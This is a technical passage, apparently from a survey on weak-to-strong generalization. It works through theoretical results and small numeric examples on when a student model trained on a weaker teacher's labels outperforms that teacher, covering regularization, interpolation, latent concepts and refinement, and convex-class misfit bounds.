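If the teacher's penalty is at or above this value, a student trained by ordinary ridge regression never beats the teacher. A lower penalty leaves the teacher under-regularized, which the student can correct. When weak labels outnumber features, any sufficiently small positive penalty on the student lets it beat the teacher. When features outnumber weak labels, the student loses some information because it has too few labels. It can then beat the teacher only if the teacher is more than slightly under-regularized and the student's penalty lies within a certain range.

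An under-regularized teacher has weights that are too large because it has fit noise. With equal variances and very many weak labels, the student's weights are the teacher's divided by $1+\text{penalty}$. If the true weights are $(1,0)$ and the teacher's are $(1.2,\,0.6)$, the teacher's error is 0.40. A penalty of 0.5 moves the student to $(0.8,\,0.4)$ and halves the error. The earlier teacher at $(0.9,\,0.3)$ already has the best length for its direction, so shrinking both weights by the same factor increases the error.

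This mechanism depends on a badly tuned teacher, which could also be improved by increasing its own penalty. To beat a well-tuned teacher, the student in this setting needs some information about the direction of the true parameter vector. Moniri and Hassani model this with a weighted penalty that is much lighter along one direction, which they assume the student learned in pretraining. Let $\zeta$ be the correlation between that direction and the true parameter vector, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The weighting lowers the student's error by an amount proportional to $\zeta^2$.

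The experiments tested correlations of 0, 0.68, 0.89 and 0.98 between the favoured direction and the truth, against a teacher with the best possible penalty. At low correlations the student never beat the teacher, whatever its own penalty, but at high correlations it did for some penalties. The favoured direction must therefore be quite close to the truth, not just related to it.

### A shortage of weak labels can do the same job

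In Zeinalpour and Najafi's regression problem, the student has no advantage over its teacher and is limited only by the number of weak labels, $m$. Both models use minimum-norm interpolation on the same $p$ features. If $m$ is at least $p$, the student reproduces the teacher exactly. If $m$ is smaller, the student keeps only the part of the teacher's weight vector that lies in the span of its $m$ training inputs.

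That space is random, but it tends to align with directions of high variance. With two features of variance 1 and 0.01 and a single weak label, the student keeps on average 91% of the teacher's weight on the first feature and 9% on the second. These shares always add up to the number of weak labels, so with each new label the student keeps more of the teacher's signal and more of its error.

This mechanism therefore requires unequal variances. If all $p$ features have the same variance, the student keeps an average share $m/p$ of both the teacher's signal and its error. The student's expected gain is then $1-m/p$ times the difference between the teacher's error and the error of always predicting zero, so on average it beats only teachers that do worse than always predicting zero.

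Zeinalpour and Najafi analyze the case where the $i$-th feature has variance $i^{-\alpha}$. The true weights are random and have the same average size for every feature, so high-variance features account for more of the true function. The teacher has fewer noisy labels than features. As $p$ grows, with $m$ a fixed share of $p$, a student with $\alpha$ between 1 and 2 improves on the teacher on average for every share below 1. If $\alpha$ is between 2 and about 2.4, the student improves on average only above a critical share.

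When $\alpha$ is slightly above 2 and the noise is low, the number of weak labels has to grow with $p$ for the student to beat the teacher. With more noise, the student can beat the teacher with very few weak labels or with many, but not with a number in between. In simulations with 400 features, 200 true labels, $\alpha=2.2$ and a noise variance of 2, the student did better than the teacher with one or two weak labels, worse with 3 to 29, and better again with 30 or more.

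They also return to Medvedev and colleagues' linear model, but train the student to convergence. Either the number of weak labels or the number of student features can then be the limiting quantity, which they call the active bottleneck. It has to be large enough for the student to learn the truth but too small for the student to learn all of the teacher's error. If either number is below the number of coordinates that contain the truth, the student does worse than its teacher.

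For example, suppose there are 400 coordinates, 20 of which contain the truth, and the teacher has 16 random features and the student 320. Their formulas predict that the student beats its teacher with about 45 to 143 weak labels, and again above about 649. In the lower range, the number of labels limits the student. Between the ranges, the student does worse than its teacher, especially near 320 labels, where there are as many labels as student features and small irregularities in the data cause large errors. In the upper range, the student is limited by its 320 features, and more labels only help.

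### Where the truth has to lie

For both interpolation and early stopping, the guarantee requires the truth to lie in the directions that the rule favours. The second early-stopping case has the same rule, stopping time and teacher accuracy as the first, but the truth lies in the slow direction, and the student's error is ten times its teacher's. Interpolation would also fail if the true feature in Wu and Sahai's example were one of the student's low-variance features. The ratio of survival to contamination would then be about $\rho\,n^{u/2-1}$, which tends to zero throughout the theorem's range, even if every label is correct.

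The student can beat the teacher under weaker conditions than the guarantee requires. Dropping a direction replaces the teacher's error there with an error equal to the truth's component there, which helps whenever the teacher's error is larger. Suppose the truth is $(1,\,0.1)$ instead of $(1,0)$, with the teacher still at $(0.9,\,0.3)$. In the slow direction, the teacher is off by 0.2 and the truth's component is only 0.1, so the student at $t=5$ still has a lower total error than the teacher, 0.019 against 0.05. If the truth were $(1,\,0.2)$, the teacher would be off by only 0.1 in that direction, and the same student would have a higher total error than the teacher, 0.046 against 0.02.

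## Latent concepts: the student already holds what the teacher points to

Interpolation and early stopping help only if the truth lies in the directions the student favours. In a language model, that bias comes largely from pretraining, so pretraining may account for most of the student's gain over its supervisor. On this view, the student can already do the task, and the weak labels only indicate which of its abilities to use.

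### The case for selection

Somerstep and colleagues had a small model, Falcon-7B, answer questions in the style of a pirate. It got the style right but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman as the star of *The Left Handed Gun*. The researchers then showed GPT-3.5 some weak pirate answers to other questions and asked it who starred in the film. GPT-3.5 picked up the style from those answers and used its own knowledge to name Newman.

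If weak supervision works this way, bad labels can be good enough because the student only has to choose among a few alternatives it already knows. That takes much less information than learning a function from scratch, and the labels only have to favour the right alternative over the others.

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of pretraining checkpoints from two families of open language models, Pythia and OLMo. Early checkpoints failed to beat their teachers and later ones succeeded, with a fairly sharp transition. This is some evidence for the selection view, though pretraining also improves a model in other ways.

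Their theory concerns a student that must find one direction among $d$ dimensions, on a task with no linear or quadratic trend. A student that starts at a random direction and trains on a number of examples proportional to $d$ gets essentially no closer to the true direction, even with true labels. If pretraining has placed the student in a small region around the true direction, weak labels pull it closer as long as its distance from that direction exceeds $\phi/\mu$, where $\phi$ bounds how much the teacher's errors change the gradient and $\mu$ measures the strength of the pull.

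This inequality alone does not show that training on weak labels makes the student better than its teacher. The gradient of the weak loss is zero at the teacher's direction, so a teacher inside the region is already within $\phi/\mu$ of the truth. If the teacher is outside the region, a student that starts inside it is, before training on any weak labels, already closer to the truth than the teacher.

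Pretraining is also not necessary in general for a student to beat its weak supervisor, since Wu and Sahai's student has none. Yao and colleagues accept this and limit their claim to language models.

### A mixture of concepts

Somerstep and colleagues treat the student as a mixture of $K$ hidden concepts. With probability $\alpha_k$ it uses concept $k$, and its answer to input $x$ is then $\beta_k\cdot x$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. One of these concepts, $k^*$, is the right one for the task, so the ideal fine-tuned student would always use it. One can sample the student's answers but not see which concept produced them.

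The teacher also uses the right concept, but imperfectly. A noisy teacher has the right weights and extra random noise, while a biased teacher has a wrong weight vector, $\beta^w$. The concept vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The biased teacher's vector has a dot product between 0 and 1 with the right concept and 0 with the others.

Suppose there are three uncorrelated features with mean 0 and variance 1, so that squared error is the squared distance between weight vectors. The right concept is $(1,0,0)$, which the student uses 20% of the time; otherwise it uses $(0,1,0)$. Its average prediction is therefore $(0.2,\,0.8,\,0)$, with an error of 1.28. The teacher, at $(0.8,\,0,\,0.6)$, gives the relevant feature slightly too little weight and also relies on an irrelevant one, but its error is only 0.40.

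### Plain fine-tuning blends two errors

Somerstep and colleagues model plain fine-tuning as fitting a linear function to the weak labels, with a penalty $\eta$ for moving away from the student's original average prediction. The penalty stands for the fact that fine-tuning is usually brief and changes only some of a model's weights. With many labels, the result is

$$\text{student}=\frac{\text{teacher}+\eta\times\text{original student}}{1+\eta}.$$

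Both ingredients are wrong, and the truth is generally not on the line between them. Writing $\epsilon_w^2$ and $\epsilon_P^2$ for the errors of the teacher and the original student, and $c$ for the teacher's overlap with the right concept, the student's error is

$$\frac{\epsilon_w^2+\eta^2\epsilon_P^2+2\eta\,(1-\alpha_{k^*})(1-c)}{(1+\eta)^2}.$$

The lower bound in Somerstep and colleagues' Proposition 3.2 is the same but with half the last term. When the teacher is biased and the student does not already use the right concept every time, this bound is positive for every penalty.

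Because of this, the student cannot reach the truth, but it can still beat its teacher. In the example, a penalty of about 0.21 puts the student at $(0.69,\,0.14,\,0.49)$, with an error of 0.36 against the teacher's 0.40. A small penalty helps whenever $\epsilon_w^2$ is greater than $(1-\alpha_{k^*})(1-c)$. With a teacher at $(0.6,\,0,\,0)$, the condition fails because 0.16 is less than 0.32, and every penalty makes the student worse than its teacher.

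The student can improve slightly without having the right concept. If it originally used $(0,1,0)$ every time, a penalty of 1/9 would still reduce the error from 0.40 to 0.38, because the pull towards the original student shrinks the teacher's error on the third feature by more than the error it adds elsewhere.

The result also depends on the teacher being biased. With a noisy teacher and no penalty, plain fine-tuning reaches the truth, but it needs more labels than with a good teacher.

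Somerstep and colleagues also use a stricter standard than the OpenAI researchers, who compared the fine-tuned student with its teacher. They say that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student beats its own untuned version. In their tests on mathematical problems, plain fine-tuning often made GPT-3.5-Turbo worse. A student can get worse in this way and still be better than its teacher.

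### Why plain fine-tuning succeeds in other models

The student in this model can choose any linear function, including the teacher's. Its features also have equal variance, so no direction is harder to learn than another. Only a penalty therefore distinguishes the teacher's error from the true function, and it pulls the student towards the wrong solution. By contrast, Charikar and colleagues' student cannot represent some of the teacher's error, and Wu and Sahai's student favours high-variance features, which the true function depends on.

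Plain fine-tuning also works here if we make a small change to the student and let it only reweight its own concepts. Its prediction must then have the form $(t,\,1-t,\,0)$ with $t$ between 0 and 1. The prediction of this form nearest to the teacher is $(0.9,\,0.1,\,0)$, with an error of 0.02. These predictions form a convex class that contains the truth, so Charikar and colleagues' theorem applies. The misfit and the gain are both 0.38.

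Somerstep and colleagues prove a result of this kind for any number of concepts, but they present it only as an analogy, because nobody can extract a language model's concepts and reweight them directly. A prompt can change the concepts' weights indirectly.

### Refinement: infer the concept, then answer again

In refinement, the student is fine-tuned on its own answers, never on the teacher's. To produce them, the student answers many new questions, each in a prompt that begins with a few of the teacher's question–answer pairs.

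The theory assumes that the student treats the pairs $(x_j,y'_j)$ in the prompt as evidence about the concept and updates its weights by Bayes' rule:

$$\text{new weight of concept }k\ \propto\ \alpha_k\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y'_j-\beta_k\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big).$$

In the example with $\sigma^2=1$, a typical pair multiplies the odds of the right concept by $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2. With a perfect teacher the factor would be $e$, about 2.7. The teacher's reliance on the third feature doesn't bias the inference, because on average it worsens the fit of both concepts by the same amount.

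Individual pairs vary a lot, however. By a rough calculation, 20 pairs leave the student favouring the wrong concept in about 5% of prompts, and 40 pairs in less than 1%. With 20 pairs, the refined student ends up near $(0.95,\,0.05,\,0)$:

| Predictor | Weights | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Original student | (0.2, 0.8, 0) | 1.28 |
| Teacher | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.40 |
| Plain fine-tuning, best penalty | (0.69, 0.14, 0.49) | 0.36 |
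| Nearest mixture of concepts | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.02 |
| Refinement, 20 pairs per prompt | about (0.95, 0.05, 0) | about 0.005 |

Somerstep and colleagues' Theorem 4.3 gives the general rate. With $d$ features, $n$ pairs in each prompt and $N$ refined answers, the student's error is, up to constants, at most

$$\frac{d\sigma^2}{N}+\sum_{k\ne k^*}\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_{k^*}}\,e^{-n\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{c^2}{36\,\sigma^2}\ \text{ for a biased teacher.}$$

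A worse teacher has a smaller $c$, which slows the inference. But as long as $c$ is above zero, the teacher's flaws have no lasting effect on the student's answers.

The negative result for plain fine-tuning needed only a biased teacher, a student free to fit any linear function and a penalty towards its original average. The refinement theorem assumes considerably more:

- The student already has the right concept, with some weight on it, and makes no systematic errors when using it.
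- The teacher's outputs resemble the right concept and have no overlap with the wrong ones.
- The student treats the pairs in a prompt as independent examples of one concept and updates as a Bayesian would.

The refinement guarantee requires the student to have the right concept, since the student can only select among the concepts it has. The guarantee also requires some restriction on the teacher's overlap with wrong concepts. For example, a teacher at $(0.5,\,0.6,\,0)$ would have an error of 0.61, but its answers would match the wrong concept $(0,1,0)$ slightly better than the right one. With enough pairs, the student would converge on that wrong concept, which has an error of 2.

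Somerstep and colleagues ran into a practical version of this problem. They wanted a student model to write about women more often in stories about male-dominated jobs. The training biographies were of women but contained deliberate errors about their achievements. When the student had to infer the underlying values from them, it picked up toxic values. They instead asked it to improve each biography separately, without inferring anything.

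In the pirate experiment, refinement worked as the theory suggests. Llama 2 7B was the teacher and GPT-4o-mini was the student. GPT-4o graded the refined student's answers to factual questions at 7.3 out of 10 for content and 8.0 for style. The comparison method, which trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on the weak answers and then GPT-4o-mini on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers, scored 8.4 for style but only 3.8 for content. On mathematics, refinement improved GPT-3.5-Turbo but gave GPT-4o-mini only limited gains.

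### The limits of refinement

In August 2025, several of the same researchers published a less favourable analysis, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025). They allow the task to require a mixture of concepts and find that plain training, even with unlimited data, doesn't reach the exact target unless the errors of the teacher and the original student happen to cancel.

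Refinement misses the target whenever the student can misidentify the concept behind the weak answers. Suppose that the target is 70% pirate and 30% ordinary speech, and the student identifies either style correctly 90% of the time. The share of pirate answers after refinement is then

$$0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1=66\%,$$

however many questions it answers. This is compatible with the earlier theorem, in which the target is a single concept and the number of pairs per prompt grows. Longer prompts won't necessarily fix a mixed target. If the pairs in a prompt are themselves a 70–30 mixture, a student that assumes they all share one concept will become certain of the pirate and never speak normally.

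Asking the student to correct one weak answer at a time has a similar limit. It works on questions where different concepts lead to clearly different weak answers, but leaves an error where those answers look alike or where the teacher's flaws are not the kind the student expects.

To show that the target is reachable, Somerstep and colleagues propose a "deconvolution-based procedure", which separates the concepts explicitly:

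1. Fit a mixture to the student's original outputs to learn how it answers under each concept, and to weak outputs from the same setting to learn what each concept looks like in a weak model.
2. Fit another mixture to the teacher's labels to learn how often the task calls for each concept.
3. Match each concept in the teacher's labels to the most similar one from the first step.
4. Combine the student's way of answering under each concept with the frequencies from the teacher's labels.

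The teacher thus supplies only the frequency of each concept. If 70% of its labels belong to the concept that matches $(1,0,0)$ and 30% to the one that matches $(0,1,0)$, the final prediction is $(0.7,\,0.3,\,0)$, regardless of errors in the labels.

The procedure reaches the target under strong assumptions. The inputs, and how the student answers under each concept, must be the same in the original and target settings. The concepts must follow known types of distribution that can be distinguished using the data. In the linear case, it is enough that no concept's weight vector is a weighted sum of the others. Each weak concept must be closer to its counterpart than to any other by a clear margin, or step 3 will match the wrong ones. The fitted mixtures must also converge to the true ones as the data grow.

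The first step also uses weak outputs from the original setting, which often don't exist. The proposed substitute is to match the teacher's concepts directly to the student's. Somerstep and colleagues call the whole procedure idealized and perhaps impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

They did try a simple version on a persona task. They grouped GPT-4o-mini's own answers into clusters, picked the cluster most similar to the teacher's answers and fine-tuned the model on it. The model learned the persona without losing accuracy. Refinement transferred the persona only partly, and plain training reduced accuracy. But two distinct personas are an easy case for matching.

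A student can beat its teacher without reaching the exact target. The refined student near $(0.95,\,0.05,\,0)$ also misses it, but its error is about one eightieth of its teacher's.

### Feature elicitation: a subspace but not a direction

Selection requires the student to already have complete answers. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume less. They study a model that learns to score inputs, where the true score is a sum over several tasks and each task's term depends on the input only through one direction. For each task, pretraining has given the student a subspace that contains this direction, but not the direction itself. In their simulation, the inputs have 1,024 dimensions and each subspace has $s=128$.

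The student is a two-layer network with a separate group of neurons for each task. Before fine-tuning, the neurons for the target task point in random directions that lie almost entirely within the right subspace. The teacher is a small network that has already learned the target task well.

At each step the student generates an input, the teacher gives it a score $y$, and the student takes a gradient step using $ye^y$ instead of $y$. Let $z$ be a neuron's alignment with the true direction, where 1 is perfect. A useful neuron starts at about $1/\sqrt s$, or 0.09. With the transformed scores, $z$ grows at a rate proportional to $z$, so early progress compounds. With the raw scores of the fourth-degree function in the simulation, the rate would be proportional to $z^3$, which is initially 128 times smaller than $z$. The rates differ because the raw score has no linear or quadratic trend along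 the true direction, but its square has a quadratic one, and $ye^y=y+y^2+\dots$ includes the square.

The proof depends mainly on nearly all the inputs lying in the target task's subspace. The share outside it must be small compared with $1/\sqrt s$. The student then searches 128 dimensions instead of 1,024, and the neurons for other tasks hardly change. The number of steps grows roughly as $s^{3/2}$, regardless of the full input dimension. The proof also requires the teacher's errors to be at most of order $1/\sqrt s$ and the target function to be even, meaning it gives $t$ and $-t$ the same score.

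In the simulation, target neurons that started with enough alignment and suitable signs reached an alignment of about 0.95 after 10,000 steps, while the neurons for the other task kept their original direction. Standard fine-tuning on true scores pulled the other task's neurons towards the target direction before it had finished learning the target task. But standard fine-tuning used inputs from all directions and untransformed scores, so the comparison doesn't show that weak labels are better than true ones.

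The theorem guarantees alignment only up to an error of at least the same order as the teacher's, so it does not establish a gain on the target task. Awano and Suzuki count the student as surpassing its teacher because it also keeps features for other tasks, which the specialized teacher never had. They prove this for the directions of the neurons and leave open what happens to the scores when the output layer is also trained.

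### Two ways of having a concept

In the mixture model, a concept is a complete way of answering that the student already uses some of the time. The weak labels change how often the student uses it. Because the concepts are separate alternatives, the student avoids all of the teacher's flaws by choosing the right one.

A student can also have a concept as a direction in its representation, even if no part of the student uses it yet. Fine-tuning then has to find the direction or give it the right weight, and the student can learn the teacher's errors in the process. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the student's representation contained exactly the right feature, but the student still copied the teacher's excessive weight of 1.2.

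A student can have a concept as a direction without having it as a way of answering, and vice versa. A model might encode whether a sentence is true without basing its answers on that, and it might imitate a pirate well without having a single "pirate" direction. Whether the truth must be linearly decodable is a separate question. Prompting can help distinguish the two cases. If a few examples bring out the right behaviour without fine-tuning, the student has the concept as a way of answering. If they don't, the concept may still be there as a direction, but refinement has no way of answering to select.

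## Does the guarantee need a convex class that contains the truth?

A student that can only reweight its own concepts never does worse than its teacher on average squared error, because its predictions form a convex class that contains the truth. The predictions of most neural networks don't form such a class, so it matters whether Charikar and colleagues' theorem needs these two assumptions or only uses them to shorten the proof. We can settle this by considering only students that predict the same number on every input.

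### Five students that predict a constant

Suppose the truth is 0 everywhere and the teacher always predicts 2, so its squared error is 4. The student picks the constant in its class that is nearest to 2:

| Constants available to the student | Convex? | Contains the truth? | Student | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | No | Yes | 3 | 9 | −5 |
| 0 and 5 | No | Yes | 0 | 0 | 4 |
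| 3 and above | Yes | No | 3 | 9 | −5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | Yes | No | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 5 | No | No | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The first student meets every condition of the theorem except convexity, and its error is more than twice its teacher's, so the guarantee needs convexity. The third student shows that the guarantee needs realizability too. A student can still gain without these assumptions. The second student is perfect without convexity, the fourth gains without realizability, and the fifth gains without either.

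Making a class convex can even remove the student's gain. If we add every weighted average of 0 and 5 to the second class, it contains the teacher's 2, and the student copies the teacher. Making the first class convex also leads the student to copy the teacher, but in that case copying improves the student's result.

### A class that nearly contains the truth

The third student may seem to conflict with Theorem 2, which allows the class to miss the truth and adds an error term of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the squared distance from the truth to the class. There is no conflict, because $\varepsilon$ is 9 here. Charikar and colleagues' proof gives the constants. With unlimited weak labels, the terms to add to the bound are

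$$2\varepsilon+2\sqrt{\varepsilon}\left(\sqrt{\text{teacher's error}}+\sqrt{A}\right),$$

where $A$ is the squared distance between the student and the best function in its class. For the third student this comes to 30, against a misfit of 1, so the theorem only promises an error of at most 33.

If the class instead contains every constant from 0.1 to 1, the student is again at 1, but the extra terms shrink to 0.6. The misfit is still 1, so the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.4, and the actual gain is 3. For the reversed KL objective, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has a bound with a term of the same order.

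A small $\varepsilon$ does not by itself guarantee that the student beats its teacher. Suppose the truth is 0, the class contains every constant from 0.1 upwards, and the teacher predicts 0.05. The student then predicts 0.1, and its error is four times the teacher's, though both errors are tiny. The teacher is already better than anything in the student's class. However, projection onto a convex class never moves two points further apart, so the square root of the student's error exceeds the square root of the teacher's by at most $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

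### One small step towards the truth

Under squared error, the student's gain over the teacher equals the misfit plus $2E[(w-s)(s-g)]$, where $w$ is the teacher, $s$ the student and $g$ the truth. For the first student, the cross term $E[(w-s)(s-g)]$ is $(2-3)(3-0)=-3$, so the gain is $1-6=-5$. Convexity and realizability together ensure that the cross term is not negative, but a gain only requires it to be greater than minus half the misfit.

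The proof only needs the class to allow arbitrarily small steps from the student straight towards the truth. The class need not contain the rest of the line or the truth itself. The fourth student can take such steps (from 1 to 0.99, for example), unlike the first and third, and its gain of 3 is at least its misfit of 1. Convexity and realizability together guarantee that these steps exist wherever training leaves the student.

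An intermediate assumption is that the class contains the whole line segment from each of its members to the truth. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) calls a point that every member connects to in this way a centre of the class, and calls a class with at least one centre star-shaped. A star-shaped class need not be convex. For example, two crossing lines have a centre where they meet.

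Even if small steps are impossible, a single point on the line can help. Suppose the class contains the point a fraction $t$ of the way from the student to the truth. Since that point is no nearer to the teacher than the student is, $2E[(w-s)(s-g)]$ is at least $-t$ times the student's error, and therefore

$$\text{student's error}\ \le\ \frac{\text{teacher's error}-\text{misfit}}{1-t}.$$

With $t=1/4$, the student is guaranteed to beat the teacher if its misfit is more than a quarter of the teacher's error. As $t$ approaches 0, this becomes the original theorem. If the only available point is the truth, as with the student that chooses between 0 and 3, $t$ is 1 and there is no bound.

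### Averaging k students

Mulgund and Pabbaraju deal with non-convex classes by changing the student. Instead of one classification head, it trains $k$ heads and a set of weights, and outputs the weighted average of their predicted probabilities. Their Theorem 4.3 then assumes that

- one of the original heads reproduces the truth exactly,
- the heads do not predict probabilities too close to 0 or 1, which a penalty on large weights can ensure, and
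- training brings the reversed KL objective close to its minimum over all averages of $k$ heads.

Under these assumptions, the reduction in cross-entropy is at least the misfit minus a term of order $1/\sqrt k$, or $\sqrt{c/k}$ with $c$ classes. Halving this term requires four times as many heads.

The argument starts from the set of all weighted averages of any number of heads. This set is convex and contains the truth, so its nearest point to the teacher satisfies the original theorem. That point may combine an enormous number of heads, but we can approximate it by drawing $k$ of them with probabilities equal to their weights and averaging the draws. This raises the misfit by order $1/k$ on average, so some set of $k$ heads does at least that well. Because a divergence behaves like a squared distance, a difference of order $1/k$ in misfit can mean a distance of order $1/\sqrt k$ between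 predictions, and a similar difference in true loss.

This result guarantees improvement for a different student, whose class is nearly convex, and it still assumes realizability. It does not remove the convexity assumption for the original student. In the example with constants, averaging two members is enough to turn {0, 3} or {0, 5} into a full interval, and under squared error both students then copy the teacher. The student with {0, 3} avoids a loss of 5, while the student with {0, 5} gives up a gain of 4.

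In experiments with $k$ = 1, 10, 50 and 100 heads, the difference between misfit and gain fell as $k$ grew on every dataset except ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes make $c/k$ large. But the gain on real data stayed below the misfit. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of this gap to a failure of realizability, since even students trained on true labels had a noticeable test loss. When they treated the best student's predictions as the truth, gain and misfit were closer. On all four language datasets, the weakly trained students still had a lower loss than their teacher, which is consistent with realizability affecting the size of the guaranteed gain but not being necessary for gain.

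### Averaging over teachers

Xu and colleagues drop both assumptions, and put a condition on how teachers and students vary together in their place. Imagine repeating the whole procedure many times, with new training data and new random choices. Different teachers may then lead to the same student. Let $\bar w$ be the average prediction of the teachers that could have led to the student $s$, weighted by their probabilities. (This is the "posterior mean" teacher.) For squared error, with every average taken over the repetitions as well as the inputs,

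$$\text{average gain}\ \ge\ \text{average misfit}-2\sqrt{\text{student's average error}}\,\sqrt{E[(s-\bar w)^2]}.$$

This follows from the exact test. For a given student, averaging the cross term over its possible teachers replaces $w$ with $\bar w$. The average cross term is therefore zero when the student equals the average teacher, and the average gain equals the average misfit.

Suppose the truth is 0, the teacher predicts 1 or 3 with equal probability, and the student can choose only 2 or 10. This class is not convex and does not contain the truth. The student chooses 2 in either case, which is the average of the teacher's two possible predictions. The teacher's squared error is 1 or 9, averaging 5, while the student's is always 4. The average gain and the average misfit are therefore both 1.

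The average gain would be 1 whatever constant the truth was, because the calculation doesn't use the truth. This is consistent with the argument that every gain has a mirror image, which concerns one teacher and one student and still applies to each such pair. If the truth is 0, the student does worse than the teacher at 1 and better than the teacher at 3.

For cross-entropy, the student has to match the average of the teachers' log-odds instead of their probabilities. Suppose one teacher gives "yes" a probability of 50% and the other 90%, or odds of 1:1 and 9:1. The average of their log-odds corresponds to odds of 3:1, so the student should predict 75%. Its cross-entropy is then 0.112 lower than the teachers' average, again whatever the true probability of "yes" is.

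The averaging condition neither implies convexity and realizability nor follows from them. If there is only one possible teacher, $\bar w$ is that teacher, so the only student that meets the condition copies it and gains nothing. Charikar and colleagues' theorem can still guarantee a gain in that case, as it did in the earlier two-dimensional example. Conversely, only the averaging condition applies to the class {2, 10}.

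The inequality holds without either assumption, but then it may not guarantee any improvement over the teacher. For the student that chooses between 0 and 3 and has a single possible teacher at 2, the misfit is 1 and the leftover term is $2\times3\times1=6$. The inequality therefore allows the student's error to exceed the teacher's by 5, which is the actual difference. Xu and colleagues note that convexity keeps the exact cross term from weakening the bound and so recovers the earlier theorem. Recovering it also requires realizability, as the class of constants from 3 upwards shows.

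In one worked example, the leftover term vanishes while the misfit does not. The task is linear regression with inputs that vary equally in all directions, and the student uses ridge regression on random features. The teacher's weights vary randomly around a fixed mean with variance $B$, and there are $\gamma < 1$ weak labels per input dimension. When the student is much larger than the teacher and the number of dimensions grows, the misfit and the average gain both tend to $B(1-\gamma)$.

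The teachers in this example are very poor, though. The length of their mean weight vector stays bounded as the number of dimensions grows, so whatever the teachers have in common disappears from their predictions. For any fixed truth, their average error then exceeds the error of always predicting 0 by $B$. If $B$ is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.4 and the truth has an average square of 1, the teacher's error is 2, the student's is 1.4, and always predicting 0 gives an error of 1. The student improves on the teacher by dropping noise, much as Zeinalpour and Najafi's student does when all features have equal variance.

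Xu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 and Qwen students on the combined predictions of several weak teachers, and these students had a lower test loss than students trained on one teacher's predictions. This is evidence that averaging teachers helps, but it is weaker evidence that a student with one teacher ends up near the average by itself, as the condition requires.

### Networks trained end to end

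In the theorem, convexity means that the average of any two functions the network can compute is also a function it can compute. People often call neural network training non-convex in a different sense, that the loss is a non-convex function of the weights. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018) proved in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* that the class of functions is never convex for a network of fixed size with any of the usual activation functions.

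For many activation functions, including ReLU and the sigmoid, the class of networks of a given size is not even nearly convex. The average of two networks can be arbitrarily far from every network of that size, measured at the input where they differ most. This is because multiplying a network's output by a constant gives another network of the same size, so scaling up both networks also scales up the gap between their average and the class. Replacing convexity with star-shapedness does not solve the problem, because the truth would have to be a centre of the class. The zero function is a centre, but the class has at most as many linearly independent centres as the network has parameters, and there is no reason to expect the truth to be one of them.

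Petersen and colleagues also found that some functions have no nearest network. A network can keep getting closer to such a function, but only if its weights grow without limit. If the teacher is one of these functions, no student minimizes the misfit exactly.

A single ReLU unit is enough for end-to-end training to fail. Suppose the student computes $b\max(0,ax)$ and trains both $a$ and $b$, the inputs are standard Gaussian, and

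$$\text{truth}=\max(0,-x),\qquad \text{teacher}=1.2\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x).$$

The teacher is right for negative inputs and wrong for positive ones, and the student can fit only one side. Fitting the positive side leaves a misfit of 0.5, and fitting the negative side leaves 0.72, so a student that minimizes misfit learns $1.2\max(0,x)$. The student's error is then 1.22, compared with the teacher's 0.72, even though the student's class contains the truth.

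However, gradient descent may not find that student. If it starts with a negative $a$ and a positive $b$ and takes small steps, it fits the negative side and gets stuck at the truth, which fits the weak labels less well than that student does. The outcome therefore depends on the starting weights.

Part of the theorem still holds under end-to-end training. If the network ends in a linear layer and training has converged, that layer must be the best head for the final representation, because otherwise changing it alone would reduce the misfit. The available heads form a convex class, so if one of them reproduces the truth, the gain equals the misfit, even if the rest of the network is non-convex. In the ReLU example, the perfect student has a hidden unit that responds to negative inputs, and that student's gain and misfit are both 0.72. The other student's hidden unit responds only to positive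 inputs, so no head can recover the truth from it.

This condition applies to the representation after training on weak labels. Good pretraining does not ensure it, because fine-tuning can remove features needed to represent the truth and add features that fit the teacher's mistakes.

Charikar and colleagues tested a milder kind of non-convexity by keeping the representation fixed and applying a tanh, ReLU or sigmoid function after the linear head. On synthetic data, the gain still closely followed the misfit, although their theorem does not predict this.

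Oh and colleagues have a proof for a student that learns its own features by gradient descent. The student is a two-layer ReLU network with a trained first layer and a fixed second one. The average of two such students generally needs twice as many hidden units, so the class is not convex. Each input has three patches, two with patterns that carry information about the label and one with noise. The patterns are either easy or hard, like a dog's face and its tail. A hard pattern can appear with either sign, so the linear teacher can only guess on inputs where both patterns are hard. If such inputs make up a share $p_h$ of the data, the teacher's error is about $p_h/2$.

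The student can use separate hidden units for the two signs. It learns the hard patterns mainly from inputs that also contain an easy one, because the teacher labels those correctly. With enough weak labels, its error becomes much smaller than the teacher's, even if it fits every training label. With too few weak labels, its error is at least $0.12\,p_h$. In simulations with a teacher that was right 85.1% of the time, the student did no better than the teacher with 75 weak labels but clearly better with 2,000.

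The proof replaces convexity with assumptions about the data and the training. Inputs with both easy and hard patterns must be much more common than inputs with only hard ones, both models must find the easy patterns easier to learn than the hard ones, and the number of dimensions must be large compared with the number of examples. A convex student class is neither necessary nor sufficient for any of these conditions.

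## Must something stop the student from copying the teacher's errors?

Oh and colleagues' student can beat its teacher even when it fits every weak label, including the wrong ones, provided it has enough labels. This seems to contradict the reasoning behind the expansion and convex-class theorems, where the student wins because it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without a large penalty, or cannot fit them at all. Wu and Sahai's student is a starker case because it could represent its teacher exactly. However, Medvedev and colleagues call early stopping essential in their setting, because a student that trains for long enough ends up with all of its teacher's errors.

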